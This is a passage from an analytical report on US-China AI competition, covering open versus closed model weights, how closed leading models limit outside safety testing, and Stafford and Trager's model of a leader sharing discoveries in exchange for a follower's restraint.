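| What would count against the forecast | Two world-leading Chinese models in a row have open weights | Beijing blocks open releases by start-ups, or Alibaba publishes its best models again | Two of Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stop publishing their best weights |

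If China were ahead, Beijing could close the best models without a new law by ending automatic licences. Developers could also close the models themselves to earn more. The main reason to doubt that this would happen is that the world's best model would win China the most influence if it were free.

If the lead changed hands, American companies would be the followers. Meta would probably publish more to win back outside developers. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably keep their weights private for as long as customers paid for access, since falling to second place would not end that revenue. If either company published the weights of its best model after losing the lead, that would be strong evidence that a company's position in the race drives its secrecy.

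If Chinese models were about as good as their rivals, China would lose users by banning open releases, and those users could still get a comparable model elsewhere. Officials would have more reason to restrict particular abilities, such as hacking, than whole models. Companies would still differ in how openly they release models. Alibaba, for example, needs open releases less than a start-up does because it has a large cloud business.

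The world was closest to the third situation in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models' lag could grow to an estimated nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a change in the tests. But Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips, and American developers had made their own models harder to distil.

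The early evidence fits the forecast for that situation fairly well, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba kept its newest flagship private. If more Chinese developers closed their models while falling behind, a shortage of money would explain this better than a wish to protect a lead.

A bigger American lead would not necessarily make Washington more relaxed about secrecy or speed. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes meeting people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down but could not clearly say how big it should be.

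### The cost to safety of a closed leader

Open weights are some of the best evidence outsiders have about Chinese developers, which publish little about their own safety tests. If a Chinese developer took the lead, kept its weights private and still published no safety test results, outsiders would lose this evidence.

Outside testers could still test the model online, but the developer could watch the tests, block the testers or change the model afterwards. The testers could not remove the model's safeguards to find out what a thief could do with it. They would also learn nothing about stronger models that the developer used only internally. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold would be very hard to check if the developer never gave outsiders access to the first model that crossed it.

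Evaluators with inside access could fill much of this gap, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic. Export rules might prevent foreign evaluators from doing the same in China, because under the October draft a company might need a licence to show them its source code or training methods. Chinese evaluators would not face this obstacle, but a rival government would have to trust their reports.

Withholding weights would also make some accidents and crimes less likely, because the developer would keep control of the model. For a model that could break into well-defended networks, that benefit might well outweigh the loss of independent tests. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers published safety frameworks and gave outside evaluators access before they stopped publishing weights.

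### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader that keeps its discoveries private can offer to share them with a follower. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines when a leader would share some of its discoveries if the follower gave up a dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

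In the model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, one of which will turn out to be a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows when the breakthrough will come. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery is worth half as much to a state if the other state also has it.

Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both race from then on. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, while the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology for free. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

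Stafford and Trager give an example in which each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing it is worth −4.

| How many discoveries behind the follower is | Would the follower keep the bargain? | Would the leader keep it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, because it has a good chance of winning | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, because it has little fear of losing | Race |

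The bargain therefore works only when the follower is close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to prefer the bargain to racing. High stakes can help. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the leader would have too little to fear from a race, so it would not share whatever the size of the gap.

The result also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind stops competing, with or without a bargain, but if they are worth too much, there is a race no matter how far behind the follower is.

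Paying the follower to stay out of the race may fail in cases where sharing discoveries with it would work. As the leader pulled further ahead, it would have less reason to keep paying, and a follower that expected this would refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

The bargain can sometimes survive without good monitoring. In one version of the model, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. In another, the follower can do research secretly but may still choose not to, for example if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are very harmful.

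The closest real example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. Alliances also explain part of this gap, and some scholars deny that the treaty was an exchange. Several studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

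In AI, the follower might give up using AI to automate AI research in exchange for older training methods or safety techniques. The model's gap is a number of discoveries, so nobody knows whether a gap of six or nine months would be too small, too large or about right. The bargain would also require the US government to keep China close enough to remain a threat, while current American policy tries to make the lead as long as possible. If China led, its developers would have little to trade unless they first published less.
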